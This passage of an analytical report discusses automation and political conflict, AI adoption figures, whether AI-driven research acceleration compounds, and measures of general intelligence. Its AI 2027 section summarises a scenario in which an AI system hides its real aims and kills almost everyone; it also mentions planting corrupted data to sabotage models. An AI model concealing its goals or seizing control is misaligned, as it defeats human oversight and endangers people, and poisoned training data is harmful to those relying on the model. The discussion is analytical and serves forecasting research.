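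The dispute matters less to the question of conflict than it seems to. Neither economist studied protest or could separate the effect of machines from the effects of wars with France, bad harvests and fast population growth. Allen's conclusions about causes come from simulations and depend on how good his model is, while Crafts mainly offers better accounts of who received what. Averages also obscure the losses of the people most likely to revolt. By Crafts's figures, the number of handloom weavers rose to 240,000 in 1820 and fell to 43,000 by 1850, and their weekly pay fell from 276 pence in 1805 to 75 in 1830. Labour's share of national income rose slightly between 1805 and 1830.

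### Robots and votes for the radical right

Modern workers who lose jobs or pay to machines can respond by voting, and most don't destroy property in protest. *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) studied industrial robots and elections in fourteen western European countries from the early 1990s to 2016. It counted regions as more exposed to robots if they had specialised in industries that later bought many of them.

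A simple comparison could again mislead, for instance because firms buy robots in good times, when voters tend to be content. So the researchers predicted each country's robot purchases from purchases by the same industry in other countries. If carmakers everywhere are buying robots, the technology has probably improved, and politics in Lombardy can't be the cause. This method would still mislead if something else affected the same industries across Europe at the same time, as competition from Chinese imports did.

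Anelli and colleagues also needed to measure individuals' exposure to robots. A person's current job can hide that exposure: a man who lost a good factory job to a robot and now cleans a restaurant has an occupation that robots hardly threaten. So they estimated which job each person would probably have had in the early 1990s, given their age, sex, education and region. They then combined the risk of automation in such jobs with the speed at which the person's country was adopting robots.

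Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, applied this measure to voters in thirteen countries between 1999 and 2015. According to Bocconi University, where all three work, someone more exposed than three quarters of voters was 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than someone more exposed than only one quarter. That difference is large, given that average support for these parties was about 5 per cent. More exposed people were also less satisfied with their government and with democracy. The link remained when Anelli and colleagues accounted for hostility to immigration, fear of losing status and exposure to globalisation.

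This is good evidence that automation can change how people vote, but not that voters were trying to stop it. Some nationalist parties have proposed taxes on firms that use robots, but hostility to immigration is a much more prominent part of their appeal. Anelli and colleagues mention an experiment in which people choosing whom to lay off picked more immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was a general restructuring. Left-wing parties, which offered to compensate people who lost out from automation, gained nothing. Stanig told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that he suspected the decline of trade unions was part of the reason. If he is right, the same technology could have different political effects in a country with strong unions.

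Some workers who lose out withdraw from politics. According to Brookings, an American research institute, the political scientist Thomas Kurer found that workers in Germany, Switzerland and Britain who had lost or left routine jobs leaned to the left but were between 6 and 15 per cent more likely not to vote. Workers who had kept such jobs were more likely to turn to the populist right. The exposure measure used by Anelli and colleagues cannot separate these groups, because it predicts what job a person would have had, regardless of what happened to them. Kurer's finding fits poorly with Jedlička's view. It suggests that the threat of losing a job may drive people to resist, while the loss itself makes many of them give up, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues expect.

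None of these democracies collapsed in the period studied. Elections went on, the party systems changed, and firms kept installing robots.

### Opposition to AI so far

Jedlička calls present opposition to AI something like a rehearsal of Luddism. His examples include hunger strikes by individuals, attempts to sabotage models by planting corrupted data where developers will collect it, and strikes and bargaining by trade unions. He also cites surveys showing conflicting opinions about how AI will affect jobs and whether people can trust it. He accepts that the protests are too small to stop AI from spreading.

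They also have very different aims. Hunger strikers who want to stop the development of the most advanced models are plainly acting against AI, largely because of what they expect it to become. If there are ever enough of them to change policy, that would be a social singularity as Jedlička defines it. The Hollywood writers' union, which went on strike in 2023, wanted rules on AI, but also better pay from streaming and minimum sizes for writing teams. After almost five months it won all of these in some form. Under the agreement, a studio cannot make a writer use AI, but writers may use it if the studio consents. The writers were bargaining over who would control the technology and who would be paid, much as the Nottinghamshire knitters had done.

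A local campaign against a data centre can have even less to do with AI. Residents may object to higher electricity bills, noise or the use of scarce water, and they would object to an aluminium smelter for the same reasons. One way to tell the motives apart is to ask what concession would end the protest. The dispute is about electricity if residents would accept the building once its owner paid for a new power line, and about AI if they would oppose it even with free power for the whole town. Researchers can't draw this distinction from surveys of general unease about AI or from counts of blocked projects.

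The motive matters for forecasting because a company can settle a dispute over bills with money, but not a fear of extinction. It matters less for the immediate effect, since an AI company still has fewer chips than it planned if a town rejects its data centre over water supply.

### Conflict as a way to change course

Conflict may also have benefits, and a society without protest may simply be one in which nobody can object. In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues draw on evidence from nineteenth-century Europe, Africa and the Great Reform Act. They find that credible threats of revolution systematically led rulers to offer democratic reforms in advance, giving up some power for fear of losing all of it. Strikes and riots over AI could similarly frighten governments into protecting human influence while people still have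 plenty of it.

This would reverse part of the argument about disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues worry that institutions will drift because nobody sees a crisis. Under Jedlička's mechanisms, people may create the crisis themselves, out of fear or even misunderstanding, and so force a decision that a comfortable public would have put off. For example, a panic over exaggerated job losses might do more to preserve people's influence than an accurate report that nobody reads.

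There are reasons not to rely on organised conflict. Jedlička himself warns that a government which suppresses an uprising may strengthen the existing order for decades. Angry voters may punish immigrants instead of AI companies. Conflict can also speed up automation, because strikes give employers another reason to replace the strikers. Manchester mill owners, tired of disputes with their skilled spinners, asked the engineer Richard Roberts for a machine that could spin without them, and he patented a self-acting spinning mule in 1825.

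A threat also has to be credible, and automated police and soldiers would make it less so. The outcome may therefore depend on whether people act before or after automation. The Swing rioters had little labour left to withhold, because they acted after machines had taken much of their winter work. The Hollywood writers struck while studios still needed their scripts, and won a contract.

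## Will integration stay gradual?

Hollywood's writers had leverage in 2023 because the studios had not yet reorganised around AI. Most American companies still haven't. How long that lasts depends on how fast organisations change and how fast AI improves. By late 2026, companies were adopting AI slowly and in only a few parts of their business, while at least one leading AI company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

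### How many companies use AI, and for what

The most detailed figures come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which analyses answers to extra questions about AI in a US Census Bureau survey of businesses from the winter of 2025–26. About 18 per cent of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or IT, and these firms accounted for 32 per cent of employment. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50 to 60 per cent used it.

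Most firms that used AI used it in limited ways. Fifty-seven per cent used it in three business functions or fewer, most often in sales and marketing and least often in production, purchasing and distribution. Two thirds used it only to help people with their tasks, and just 2 per cent reported cutting jobs. About 117,000 businesses answered the survey, but Bonney and colleagues put the response rate at around 10 per cent, so the figures could be wrong if AI users were more or less willing to reply than other firms.

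Surveys of workers and executives give much higher numbers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Jeffrey Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 per cent of workers used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, for work in November 2025. In a survey of senior executives, firms that had adopted AI employed 78 per cent of the labour force, according to the trade publication TechInformed. These figures need not conflict. If ten people in an office of 200 use a chatbot to tidy up their emails, a survey of workers counts ten users, an executive may count all 200 as working for an adopter, and the manager who fills in the Census form may not know about the chatbot.

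Consumers show the same gap between trying AI and relying on it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62 per cent of Americans used generative AI in May 2026, but only a quarter of those users, or about one American in six, used it every day. In seven countries, executives at only 4 per cent of firms, on balance, expected their firm to go from using no AI to using some within three years.

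None of these surveys measures integration directly. A law firm that gives every lawyer a chatbot counts as one adopter, and so does one that has rebuilt its contract department around AI. The closest available measure is the number of functions in which a firm uses AI, and few firms were using it in many.

### When half of firms might use AI

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last holdouts join. The simplest such curve is the logistic, which assumes a constant annual growth rate for the ratio of firms that use the technology to firms that eventually will but don't yet.

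In November 2025, the US Census Bureau changed its survey question from AI use in "producing goods or services" to use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so earlier readings are not comparable. The new series starts with about 18 per cent of businesses using AI. The share was just over 21 per cent by the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed. Based on these two readings, 22 per cent is a reasonable rough forecast for July.

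Suppose every firm eventually uses AI. The ratio was then 18/82, or 0.220, in November 2025 and 22/78, or 0.282, in July 2026. It grew by a factor of 1.285 in eight months, which is 1.456 a year. Half of firms use AI when the ratio reaches 1. That takes ln(1/0.282) ÷ ln(1.456), or about 3.4 years from July 2026, which gives late 2029. Four fifths of firms use it when the ratio reaches 4, after about seven years, in 2033. Other assumptions move these dates a long way:

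| Assumption | Half of firms use AI | Four fifths use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm eventually uses AI | Late 2029 | Summer 2033 |
| 90 per cent of firms eventually do | Early 2030 | Late 2034 |
| 60 per cent of firms eventually do | Spring 2031 | Never |
| Every firm does, but the July figure was really 21 per cent | Early 2031 | End of 2035 |
| Every firm does, and the growth rate doubles after July 2026 | Early 2028 | Early 2030 |

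An error of one percentage point in a single reading delays the first date by more than a year, and errors of that size are likely. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports readings that moved between 17 and 20 per cent from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026. Growth may also have slowed already. Jeffrey Allen reports that, under the old question, the share of firms using AI rose by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025, while the fitted curve rises by only about 35 per cent in its first year. Two readings can't show which growth rate will last, so the curve is more useful as a baseline for checking later figures than as a prediction. The curve also counts a firm as soon as it uses AI for anything, so most of the reorganisation would come after the dates in the table.

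### Faster work without much more output

Software is a good place to look for the effects of deeper AI use, because programmers took up AI early and keep detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally checks before merging it. Conditions were unusually favourable, since the company paid for AI coding tools and set no limit on their use.

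Developers at one company produced about 12 per cent more pull requests when they began using AI, and nearly twice as many as before after roughly nine months of use. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and used colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to account for company-wide trends. The gains were largest in projects begun since 2022 and barely existed in the company's oldest code. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

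The extra code also doubled the number of pull requests per reviewer. Automated checks came to cover more of the code than human reviewers did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that engineers later had to undo did not rise, which suggests that quality has not fallen so far, but design flaws can take years to show up.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how far the gains carried through to finished products. They studied more than 100,000 developers and matched each new user of an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They saved 180 per cent more batches of changes, but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and released only 30 per cent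 more finished versions. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose but people's total use of new apps did not. The study relies mainly on public code, so it provides little evidence about software that companies write for their own use.

Demirer and colleagues' explanation is that AI's work and human work complement each other, so more of one is worth little without more of the other. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. If AI-written code and human review matter equally in a stage of production, the standard formula implies that doubling the code while review stays the same raises output by 21 per cent, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26 per cent. Raising output further would require more review, which a model that can review code could provide.

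AI's gains on individual tasks can translate into higher output when an organisation changes its procedures. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, by Alex Imas, describes a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 women. AI-supported screening cut the number of scan readings by radiologists by 44 per cent compared with the usual two readings per scan, and found 29 per cent more cancers. The hospitals gave radiologists a new tool and also changed who read which scan. Such changes are still rare enough that, in a survey of almost 6,000 executives, more than 80 per cent of firms reported no effect of AI on jobs or productivity over the previous three years. However, Imas sees early signs of a gain in the national figures. American productivity grew by 2.2 per cent a year from the end of 2019 to the end of 2025, and the economist Jason Furman, who used to doubt that AI was affecting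 such data, now thinks it may be contributing.

So far, companies have had time to respond to AI because it has sped up only parts of their work. They might not have that time if AI soon took over the remaining parts too.

### AI 2027 and the case for an abrupt path

The best-known account of how that could happen is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which concentrates on automating its own research. By early 2026 its AI helps it find better algorithms 50 per cent faster. In March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of a system that programs better than any person. Progress is only four times as fast as it would be with people alone, because experiments still need chips and the system lacks good judgement about which ones to run. By September a new system is better than any human researcher,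 and the company makes about a year's progress every week. The new system hides its real aims, and the company and the American government have to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending they keep using it, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other they slow down and keep control of AI, but only a very small group holds that control.

The argument doesn't depend on those dates. Much AI research is done on a computer. Somebody has an idea for training a model more efficiently, writes the code, runs an experiment and interprets the result. Once AI can do most of this, a company can run thousands of copies day and night. They find better algorithms, the company trains a more capable model on the same chips, and the new model is better at research, so the next improvement arrives sooner. 80,000 Hours points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round also leaves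 less time to check that a model is safe before it helps to build its successor.

This is the strongest case for an abrupt path because the process can continue without any hospital, court or school adopting anything. It can run inside a company that has already reorganised around AI and has strong commercial reasons to keep going. Everyone else could still be adopting last year's models at the usual pace when they learn that much more powerful ones exist.

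How abruptly AI could speed up research depends on whether the gains compound. Suppose AI doubles the pace of research once. Each year would then bring two years' worth of progress at the old rate, which is fast but steady. Now suppose the pace doubles again after every two years' worth of progress. The first two years' worth would take twelve months, the next six and the one after that three, so any number of doublings would fit within two years. In reality, some necessary resource would run out first. People disagree about whether that would happen before or after AI had become far more capable than humans.

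### What AI companies have measured

By 2026 AI companies were publishing figures on how much AI helped their research, though many of these are weak evidence. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. But the volume of code is a poor guide to progress, since the 17-fold increase in lines came with a 30 per cent increase in releases. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" in a stricter sense, for an AI system that designs and builds its successor entirely by itself, and said it had not reached that point.

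According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive with AI as without it. Staff had reported half that a few months earlier with a previous model. But people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR experiment, 16 experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved a great deal since, but there is no reason to think people have become much better at estimating their own speed.

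Other measures don't rely on people's impressions of their own work. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic compared its Mythos Preview model with human researchers on choosing the next step in a research project. The model did better in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025. However, Anthropic chose the cases, and picking the next step is easier than directing a project for a year.

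Anthropic has set a threshold for this acceleration, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic reaches it if its models' overall capabilities improve at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause. By that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. In August 2026, it said it didn't believe its models had caused a lasting doubling of this kind.

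METR's November assessment cast doubt on that conclusion. Since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that bigger training runs were not the reason. A hiring spree, a store of new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but would not explain why it had lasted a year. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also found that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration, as KSL reports in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

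Anthropic has since moved closer to METR's view. In its filing with American regulators before selling shares to the public, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. His stated reason for redacting much of METR's evidence was that the details might show other companies how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

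Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts progress several months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. METR's finding supports their concern about speed, but after one year, a doubled pace could be either a single step up or the start of a runaway process.

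### Can the feedback loop sustain itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) analyses when AI progress would keep accelerating, rather than take a single step up, even if a company added no more people or chips. In most industries progress wouldn't keep accelerating under those conditions, because each advance takes more research than the last. AI could be an exception if each advance also supplied enough extra research effort to make up for this. Cunningham works at METR, but the paper predates METR's November assessment.

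Their test multiplies three quantities:

- **The return to research**, meaning how much more efficient algorithms become when research effort grows. Both have been roughly tripling every year, so Cunningham and colleagues put this at 1.
- **The effect of better algorithms on models.** They measure it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and put it at about 6.5.
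- **The effect of better models on research**, meaning how much research effort rises with each extra point on the index. Nobody has measured this well.

Progress keeps accelerating on its own if the product of the three factors is greater than 1. With the first two factors at 1 and 6.5, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least about 15 per cent (1 × 6.5 × 0.154 ≈ 1). For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

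To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and by then Anthropic's engineers were reporting that AI made them four times as productive, which is probably too high. Even that gain works out to only about 9 per cent a point, compounded. On these numbers, AI was speeding up research, but not enough to sustain its own acceleration.

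The margin is thin, though. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about threefold to tenfold a year. At tenfold, with everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the loop would already have been sustaining itself. The threshold rises if research effort has been growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which OpenAI's 100-fold figure makes plausible. Later reports from Anthropic's staff suggest a larger productivity gain of more than 15 per cent a point, if their self-reported productivity really doubled between two models less than five points apart. But those reports concern people's own work, and research also needs experiments, which use scarce chips however productive the staff are.

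Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of better models to grow, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Such an acceleration could still be temporary. If training a model involves two equally expensive steps and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost only halves, and further progress depends on the other step. Shortages of chips, data or research judgement could similarly limit progress. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR saw no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck that would slow Anthropic over the next year, but found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important stages of training.

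The acceleration may also be narrow. AI can improve quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, because it can try again until it succeeds. It can't learn this way about school reform, because a computer can't check whether a reform worked. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. That could bring many more mathematical proofs and much more software while most of the economy changed at its old pace.

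### Can AI companies bypass slow institutions?

Narayanan and Kapoor reply to *AI 2027* that change outside the laboratory would stay slow even if the acceleration were broad, because limits such as drug trials would remain. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that the parts of a job AI speeds up are seldom the bottleneck, because earlier software has already made them fast. In some fields, AI can also help each competitor without benefiting society. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write ten times as many pages, the judge has more to read and the case may end no sooner.

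Their reply also draws on a 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, forecast what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has acknowledged. One essay is weak evidence, but it is a reason to trust forecasts of AI capabilities more than forecasts of what people will do with them.

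But AI companies may not have to wait for slow institutions. An old insurer might need ten years to rebuild its claims department around AI, while a new insurer with 20 employees could build one from scratch and take the old one's customers. Similarly, the company that He and colleagues studied gained most in its newest code. An AI company could also start such businesses itself and spend the profits on chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that this second feedback loop, in which better models bring in revenue that buys more computing power, already exists within AI companies and doesn't need the whole economy to grow faster.

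*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which governments, each afraid of falling behind its rivals, set up special economic zones where AI directs the construction of factories and robots without the usual permits. AI-run production could then grow quickly alongside the old economy, without hospitals or town councils having to change first.

Bypassing works best where one company controls every step from idea to customer, as in software, online media and some kinds of finance. It works much less well where someone else controls the slow step. The new insurer still needs a licence, and customers who trust it with their money. AI research also depends on outsiders for power and land, and they can refuse. Local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A government could override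 such opposition, and fear of a rival might persuade it to, so this step of the argument depends more on politics than on what AI can do.

Both sides could therefore be partly right. A handful of companies could change abruptly while hospitals and schools change gradually. Cunningham and colleagues warn that in such a period, a small technical lead could turn into a large difference in power between companies or countries.

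### Observations that would settle the dispute

AI companies could largely determine from their own records whether progress compounds. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. If the companies don't, METR could repeat its assessment. If Anthropic is still improving its models at about twice the old rate in late 2027, AI will have produced a one-time increase in the rate of progress. If the rate has reached four or five times the old one without a matching increase in chips and staff, the case for a runaway process will be much stronger.

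Diffusion has to be tested separately, because Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis could hold even if progress inside the laboratories sped up fivefold. On the logistic curve fitted above, about a third of American firms will be using AI by December 2027, or about 45 per cent if growth doubles. The number of business functions in which firms use AI and the gap between code written and software released would be more informative than the share of firms using it. If models became far more capable and both measures hardly moved for several years, the limits outside the laboratories would be as strong as Narayanan and Kapoor believe.

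The strongest evidence against the view that integration will stay gradual would come from regulated and physical industries, where its proponents expect the slowest change. If, by 2030, companies built around AI had taken a large share of insurance, drug development or construction from established firms while making most decisions without human review, that would show that slow institutions can be bypassed. If the new companies instead spent those years waiting for licences, trial results and connections to the power grid, integration would have stayed gradual for most people, however fast the models had improved.

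## Is intelligence one dimension or many, and would many dimensions prevent domination?

Even if an AI company bypassed slow institutions, its power would still depend on whether its rivals could match it. Kelly thinks people needn't fear a superhuman AI, partly because intelligence has many dimensions. His argument conflates three questions. The first is whether a single number can sum up a system's ability. The second is whether abilities rise together, so that a system good at mathematics is usually good at law. The third, which is the one that matters for domination, is whether one system can beat all others at whatever gives it control.

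The answers can differ, as in this invented example of three systems that testers have scored out of ten:

| System | Planning | Memory | Persuasion | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

Whether B or C is more able depends on how much weight each ability gets. With equal weights C leads by 19 points to 18, but if planning counts double, B leads by 25 to 23. Planning and memory also hardly rise together, with a correlation below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means they rise in perfect step. Yet A leads on all four abilities, so it ranks first whatever the weights.

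Intelligence could also be close to one-dimensional without any system dominating. Abilities could rise together almost perfectly across a hundred systems, so that one number described each system quite well, while the best two stayed level, each slightly ahead on half the tests.

### The weights behind a single score

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of "universal intelligence". In words, quoted by Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, it is an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula is:

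Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- **π** is the agent, meaning a rule that chooses each action from everything the agent has seen so far.
- **μ** is an environment, such as a maze or a market, which responds to actions with observations and rewards.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with total rewards limited to at most 1.
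- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program halves it, so simple environments count most.
- **Υ(π)** is the agent's universal intelligence.

Nobody can calculate the result exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program. The measure also depends on the programming language. Suppose that in one language a maze takes 2 bits and a trading game takes 4, lengths that are unrealistically short but keep the sums simple. Agent P earns 0.8 in the maze and 0.4 in the game, while agent Q earns 0.6 and 0.9. P scores 0.225 and Q about 0.206. In a language where the maze takes 4 bits and the game 2, P scores 0.15 and Q about 0.263. Changing the language alters program lengths only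 by a limited amount, but that can be enough to reverse a ranking.

So even the most general measure yields a single number only after someone has chosen the weights, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to every overall score for this reason. But their objection doesn't apply to an agent that does best in every environment. If P had earned more than Q in both environments, no choice of language could have put Q ahead.

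### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published a theorem about methods that search a finite set of options for good ones and never test the same option twice. Averaged over all possible problems, any two such methods perform equally well, which can look like a proof that no system is generally superior. In symbols, Σ P(d | f, m, a) is the same for every method a, where the sum runs over all problems f. A problem assigns a value to each option, m is the number of options tested, and P is the probability that the values found are the list d.

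Suppose two prospectors, Ann and Ben, are looking for gold at three sites in a row. Each site either has gold or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. Both drill the left site first. If Ann finds gold she drills the middle site next, and if she doesn't she drills the right one. Ben does the opposite. Each prospector strikes gold with the second hole in four of the eight arrangements.

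Now suppose that gold occurs in seams that always cover two neighbouring sites. The gold must then be at either the left and middle sites or the middle and right sites. Ann's second hole finds gold in both arrangements, and Ben's in only one. The theorem still holds, but its average includes six arrangements that never occur.

Almost all the problems in that average are like random noise, with no pattern to learn, so by the theorem's standard a trained geologist does no better than someone who drills at random. Real tasks are different because, as Liao and colleagues point out, they obey physical and semantic constraints. A system can therefore outperform its rivals on nearly every problem people actually have, and do worse only on problems that never come up in practice.

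Liao and colleagues make a more relevant argument, the "Generalist's Penalty". Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. If different tasks have different best parameters, a single model that learns all the tasks has to compromise, and it makes larger errors than a set of specialists would. The penalty grows with the squared distance between the compromise and each task's best parameters, and it is largest for tasks where a small change in parameters greatly increases the error.

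Kelly's argument depends on this trade-off, which arises only when tasks compete for the same parameters. If a machine has one dial, and translation works best at 2 while chess works best at 6, any setting makes at least one of them worse. A second dial would let the machine do both well. Large models have billions of parameters, so the trade-off may be small. Liao and colleagues recommend sending each task to a suitable specialist, but that wouldn't stop one company from owning all the specialists.

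### How far AI systems' abilities rise together

Psychologists have studied a similar question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Researchers look for the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between test-takers, and if it accounts for a large share, they call it a general factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores, and applies the same method to AI by treating each language model as a test-taker.

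He had complete results for 19 models on five tests, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One factor explained 90 per cent of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor in ten common benchmarks, as did Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that one factor explains a smaller share of the variation. The share is smaller still in *CogBattery* (2026), which gives models cognitive tasks like those psychologists use with people.

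| Study | Models | Tests | Variation the main factor explains | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% | 10% |
| Krakauer, after removing the effect of release date | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 77% | 23% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% | 25% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% | 34% |
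| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% | About 50% |
| *CogBattery* | 54 | Cognitive tasks | 39% | 61% |

The studies use different methods and samples, so their figures are only roughly comparable. Still, they suggest that the answer depends heavily on which tests researchers include. Researchers also disagree about the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić's single factor with the three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) that Burnell and colleagues found in 2023.

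A large general factor also predicts individual test scores less precisely than its percentage suggests, because the typical error depends on the square root of the unexplained share. Suppose scores on a test have a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of 20 points. Predictions from a factor that explains 75 per cent of the variation will still typically be off by 10 points, and predictions from one that explains 39 per cent by almost 16. Errors of this size are large enough to determine which of two closely matched models does better on a particular test.

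Krakauer believes that AI is becoming more specialised underneath its general factor. After he removed that factor from five tests, seven of the ten correlations between them were negative, and the average correlation was −0.24. Most of this is a mathematical result of removing the factor rather than evidence of trade-offs, because a model that is above expectation on one test must then be below it on others. If the tests have equal weight and equal leftover variance, the average correlation must be exactly −0.25. The clusters that remain are more informative. Competition mathematics still clustered with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming.

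Krakauer also reports that the main factor's share fell from 92 per cent among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent among those from late 2024 onwards. The first figure is based on eight models and the second on four, so the fall may only reflect which models had complete scores. He says that four models are too few to confirm the fall.

### What Epoch's index assumes

The method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and uses this formula:

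score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If α_b is 2, a model whose capability exceeds the difficulty by half a unit should score 73 per cent, and one that exceeds it by a full unit should score 88 per cent.

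A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so most models had no score on most of the benchmarks. The formula still lets researchers compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks those two took. Epoch AI sets the scale of its published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

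The index assumes that ability has one dimension by giving each model a single number, C_m, so it can't prove that this is true. Ho and colleagues say that the assumption is false and that they chose it for simplicity. A fairer test is how well that number predicts individual results. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it accounted for 71 per cent of the variation on average. Some of the prediction errors had a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a programming benchmark. On a benchmark that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

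Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index score even if it is very capable in its own field. This seriously limits the index's use as an early warning of domination, because a system that was superb at breaking into computers and mediocre at everything else might get an unremarkable score. That is one reason to also consult Epoch's separate indices for cybersecurity, software and mathematics.

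### Shared causes without shared ability

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the correlation between scores on different AI benchmarks. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves a model's performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on all of them. Similarly, at a school where rich parents pay for tutoring in every subject, marks in French and mathematics will rise together even if learning French doesn't help anyone with mathematics.

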